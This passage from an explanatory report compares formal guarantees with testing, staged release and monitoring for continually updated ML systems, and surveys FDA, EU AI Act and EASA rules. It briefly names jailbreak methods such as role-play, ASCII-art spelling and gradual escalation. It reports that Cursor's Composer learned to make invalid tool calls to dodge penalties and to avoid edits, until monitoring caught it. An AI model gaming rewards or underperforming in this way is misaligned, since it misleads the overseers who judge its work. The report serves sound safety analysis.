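Vassilev gives a second version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. This version has the same gap. In one of its two cases, the statement about program length is false for every blocked prompt, and the proof counts it as a failure that the checker cannot prove this false statement.

The analogy with Gödel therefore supports a weaker claim. If "harmful" describes what a prompt eventually makes a code-running agent do, and the agent has no limit on running time, Rice's theorem implies that any automatic check must let some harmful prompts through or block some harmless ones. An operator can choose to block too much, as a gate that requires proofs does.

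Experience supports the practical warning better than the theorem does. Vassilev describes attacks that hide a request in a role-play, spell out a forbidden word in ASCII art, or escalate gradually over a conversation. He also cites a large public competition in which attacks on language-model agents succeeded almost every time. No organisation can test every prompt that fits into a modern model's input.

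This counts against freezing a system as well as against trusting an adaptive one. A frozen guardrail gives attackers a fixed target, and a prompt that gets through once may keep working until someone changes the system. If the bank froze its fraud filter after a thorough test, the fraud ring would need to find only one kind of payment that the filter approves, and could then repeat it. NIST therefore argues against a "one and done" approach to security. Vassilev recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating the guardrails often, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

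Each new guardrail is also an update that needs approval. A rule that stops one attack may block genuine customers or interfere with an older rule, but a slow approval process gives the attacker more time. An operator who freezes the main model for safety may still have to update the checks around it.

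## What guarantees cost in deployed systems, and what rules demand

Companies mostly describe tests when they explain how they update models in production. Proofs are rare, even where a new version goes live every few hours.

### How operators update their models

Many operators freeze a model and seldom replace it. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, writes that most providers of large language models train on static datasets or use paid labellers, and release a new named model every few months. Between releases, any proof or test result about the model's parameters stays valid, although the model's error rate can still change if the inputs do.

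GitHub retrains the models behind Copilot, its programming assistant, and tests each candidate before release. For the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, it trains dozens of candidates and evaluates them with offline tests, trials by its own staff and experiments on live users. This model runs many times a minute, so GitHub shortened the text sent with each request to make suggestions appear faster. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes similar work on the model that completes code as the programmer types. GitHub trains that model on recent code to cover the latest syntax and software interfaces, and reported that a new version cut latency by 35%.

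An older system adapted only a small part of a model. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2014) describes how Facebook predicted whether a user would click on an ad. Decision trees turned each case into a list of features, and a linear model gave each feature a weight. The trees could stay fixed for a day or more while the linear model learned from clicks almost in real time.

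Facebook also had to deal with delayed labels, because a user's decision not to click produces no signal. The system waited for a set time before it recorded "no click". A longer wait slowed learning, and a shorter one mislabelled late clicks. A fault in the click stream could do more damage, since the model would train on advertisements that nobody appeared to click and learn to predict click rates near zero. The system could therefore disconnect the learner automatically if the incoming data changed abruptly.

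Cursor continually trains its whole Tab model on live use. The model predicts a programmer's next change, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. In Cursor's example of a reward scheme, an accepted suggestion gives a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance.

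The training method, called policy gradient, estimates how a small change in the parameters would affect the average reward. The estimate relies on suggestions from the current model, so Cursor has to release each new version before it can collect data for the next. Cursor reported that one round of release and data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

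Cursor later used the same approach for Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Each cycle turns billions of tokens from user sessions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor then runs the new version through several test suites, including its own CursorBench, to check whether the update made the model worse in unexpected ways. If the tests show no significant regression, Cursor deploys it. The cycle takes about five hours.

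Composer still learned some unwanted habits. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model made an invalid call to a software tool, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, to avoid a penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and the rate of edits fell until Cursor noticed through monitoring. Cursor fixed both problems by changing how it calculated rewards.

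### Tests, staged release and rollback

None of these safeguards has a worst-case guarantee. CursorBench and GitHub's offline tests give evidence about the cases they contain. Facebook's automatic disconnection limits the damage from some faults, but He and colleagues don't prove by how much. Of the four approaches, Facebook's comes closest to a guarantee, because the loss of its linear model is convex. With suitable step sizes and limits on the weights, the standard regret bound for online gradient descent would apply relative to the best fixed weights for the current trees, but He and colleagues chose their learning rates by experiment.

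Cursor probably has enough data to add a statistical guarantee. A two-hour cycle allows about 4,400 updates a year. To keep the chance of approving even one update that isn't an improvement below 5% a year, Cursor could give each test an error probability of about one in 88,000. Detecting a gain of two percentage points 90% of the time would then take about 120,000 cases, by the formula for a simple test in the previous section. If one Tab request in ten led to a visible suggestion, a tenth of the traffic would supply that many cases in about 43 minutes. The guarantee would cover only the average of the measured score, so it would not have stopped Composer from making broken tool calls to avoid a penalty.

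Operators can also limit the harm from a bad update after approving it. In a staged release, a new version first receives a small share of the traffic, and the operator increases that share if the results are good. In a rollback, the operator restores an earlier version. If the system learns from its own use, the operator may also need to discard the data the bad version produced, or the next round of training may bring the fault back.

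Staged release works well when feedback is fast. Suppose Tab users accept 30% of visible suggestions, and a bad update lowers this to 29%. A test at the 5% significance level would need about 18,000 visible suggestions from the update to have a 90% chance of detecting the drop. If Cursor gave the update 1% of its traffic, and one request in ten led to a visible suggestion, collecting that many would take about an hour.

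The bank would need much longer. Suppose a new fraud filter catches 70% of frauds, while the old one catches 80%. Detecting this difference takes about 155 labelled frauds. If the new filter handles 1% of payments, it receives only ten frauds a day, so the bank needs more than two weeks to collect enough frauds and another 30 days for the last labels to arrive. By then the new filter has missed about 46 more frauds than the old one would have. If the new filter had handled all payments from the start, the bank would have found the problem after about 30 days, but the filter would have missed about 3,000 more frauds than the old one.

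Investigators could shorten the wait by checking a random sample of payments immediately, but frauds are so rare that they would have to examine about 155,000 payments to find 155. Checking only suspicious payments would take less work but would miss frauds that neither filter flags as suspicious. A rollback would stop further losses but would not recover the money already lost.

### Measured costs

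Few studies measure how much guarantees reduce performance under realistic conditions. The table collects the measurements from earlier sections. Unless otherwise noted, changes in performance are relative to the same system without the guarantee.

| Guarantee | Added time or computation | Lost performance | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret bound | No field measurement | No field measurement | None |
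| Hard constraint learned during use | No field measurement | No field measurement | Simple simulations only |
| Hard quota on misses (Liu) | Not measured | Prediction intervals 2.9% to 4.1% longer | Real house prices in random order |
| Risk bound on recent errors (Lamaakal and colleagues) | Total cost 26% to 32% higher, probably without the labels for the bound | More cases go to a fallback | Image streams with simulated delays |
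| Fixed safety filter (Feng and colleagues) | See next row | Return 33% to 42% lower on train and aircraft tasks | Simulation |
| Safety filter that refines its model (Feng and colleagues) | Up to 14% of training time | Return 1% to 16% lower on the same tasks | Simulation |
| Hard limit on the age of data (Zhang and Mo) | Not measured | Data about 2.5 times as old as with a long-term constraint | Simulation |
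| Certified region of parameters (Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues) | 43 seconds to learn two tasks, compared with 16 | Accuracy on new digits 20% with a plain box, 73% with the best variant | Standard image data |
| New proof after each update (Ugare and colleagues) | Reusing the old proof makes it 2.4 times as fast on image classifiers | None, because the model is unchanged | Standard benchmarks |
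| Lifetime limit on bad approvals (Wu and colleagues) | About nine times the evaluations of a quick screening test | Fewer useful updates when gains are small | Simulation |

None of these figures comes from a product in ordinary use. The most realistic timing measurements come from the control computers of the DIII-D fusion facility. They show the overhead of reliability but not of a guarantee, because nobody proved a worst-case execution time.

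The time revalidation takes is also poorly documented. Cursor's five hours cover training, testing and release, and the company doesn't report testing time separately. For proofs, the best available figures are the time limits in the verification competition, such as 5.6 hours for the whole CIFAR-100 benchmark. These limits exclude the paperwork and independent review that a certified aircraft system or medical device also needs.

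By contrast, He and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model loses when it is left unchanged. They divided the model's average prediction error by that of a model that always predicts the average click rate. Retraining daily instead of weekly lowered this ratio by about 1%. For a company that shows billions of advertisements, such a gain could be worth a lot of money. Frequent updates may help much more in fraud detection, where fraudsters deliberately change their behaviour.

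### What the rules ask for

Regulators have taken different positions on systems that change after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts planned changes to medical devices. It first finalized its guidance on these changes in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A manufacturer submits a change control plan with its application to sell a device, and the FDA reviews them together. Updates that the plan covers then need no new marketing application, according to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

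Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists three parts of a plan: a description of the intended changes, the methods the manufacturer will use to develop, validate and implement them, and an assessment of their impact. For software that looks for tumours in scans, a plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the software still finds at least 90% of tumours in a reserved set of scans. Software that began to diagnose a different disease would need a new application.

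The guidance also covers updates the software installs automatically, so it does not rule out online adaptation. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) suggests that plans may be especially useful for devices designed to evolve over time. The FDA asks for a plan and test evidence, but not a mathematical proof that every permitted update will be safe. If the manufacturer tests many updates on the same reserved scans, it may approve a worse one by chance, so the plan should also specify when to collect new test data.

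The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications.

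Suppose a bank retrains a credit-scoring model every night. If the first assessment covered the retraining method and the limits on the model's performance, updates within those limits would not require a new assessment. The bank could describe the permitted changes precisely with a certified region of parameters, but the Act doesn't require one. The invented fraud filter would face fewer obligations, because the Act's high-risk category for credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

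For high-risk systems that keep learning, Article 15(4) also requires developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Credit scoring has this problem because a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. If a model wrongly rejects one group, the bank will collect little evidence of the mistake. The Act requires technical measures and documentation, but not a proved bound on the bias.

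These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July to postpone them, partly because of delays in preparing technical standards. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems embedded in products (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*).

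Aviation has the strictest rules on learning during use. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) limited its March 2024 guidance to models "frozen" at the time of approval. It also said it would initially exclude machine learning from components at the two most critical assurance levels. It would accept unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, only in components at one of the least critical levels.

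EASA's proposed rules of November 2025 keep the restriction on online learning. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency says it does not currently permit learning during operation in certified environments. Developers must retrain models offline and introduce each new version through a controlled, documented change, while operators monitor the system for declining performance. EASA (2026) has since proposed further guidance on reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems. Developers can train a model by reinforcement learning and then freeze it, so covering reinforcement learning does not amount to permitting online learning.

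EASA comes closer than the other two regulators to asking for a proof. Its 2024 guidance includes an objective on generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model may perform on new data than on the data used to develop it. These bounds usually assume that the new data resemble the old. EASA acknowledges that the methods for meeting the objective are less mature for unsupervised learning. In most of the guidance, EASA asks for evidence, such as representative data, robustness tests and records of changes.

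The amount of evidence required depends on how much people rely on the system. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) argued that an AI tool used by an approved organisation may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. The argument does not cover equipment on board an aircraft. The reasoning is similar to that behind a safety filter.

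Developers of the most capable general-purpose models increasingly use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for safety cases in frontier training call for structured evidence and treat full rigour as an aspiration.

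A safety case can combine a proof with weaker evidence. For the train in an earlier section, the main claim is that it never passes the stopping point. A theorem shows that the safety filter ensures this if the brakes provide at least the assumed deceleration and the calculation finishes in time. Engineers need brake tests on wet and dry rails to support the first assumption and a timing analysis to support the second. If a software update slows the calculation, the theorem is still correct, but the safety case needs a new timing analysis.

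### Whether a guarantee is worth its price

Formal guarantees are most useful when one failure does lasting harm or feedback arrives too late to prevent it. The unshielded learners that Feng and colleagues simulated crashed roughly 100 to 1,000 times per task during training, while the shielded ones never did. No operator would accept that many real train or aircraft crashes to find out which updates were bad. A shield for a real railway would depend on an assumed braking rate, but the railway could measure that rate far more safely than it could learn from collisions. Some guarantees also have only small drawbacks, such as the bank's fixed check against its list of stolen cards and, at least without drift, Liu's quota on misses.

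The argument for monitoring and quick repair is that a proof covers only the property engineers have specified, and people still have to check its assumptions while the system runs. Cursor monitored the rate of edits and found that Composer was avoiding them, which no theorem about the model's benchmark score would have revealed. A bad code suggestion also usually does little harm, because the programmer can reject it and Cursor can replace the model within hours.

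Frequent updates may also protect a system better than a fixed defence that attackers have time to study, which is the practical part of Vassilev's case against relying on one set of guardrails. Without tests, large models may go unchecked, since current verifiers can prove only narrow properties of much smaller networks. Even so, Cursor's experience is weak evidence for applying the same approach to a medical device or a train, because Cursor had hundreds of millions of requests a day, feedback within seconds and users who could ignore a mistake.

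Monitoring also depends on choosing the right measurements. Cursor could see the rate of edits fall because it was recording that rate, but a slow decline in something nobody measured could continue through many successful releases. The bank has this problem with new kinds of fraud, which appear in its records as genuine payments until customers complain. To notice new fraud sooner, it has to pay investigators to check some payments that the filter classifies as safe, and most of those checks will find nothing.
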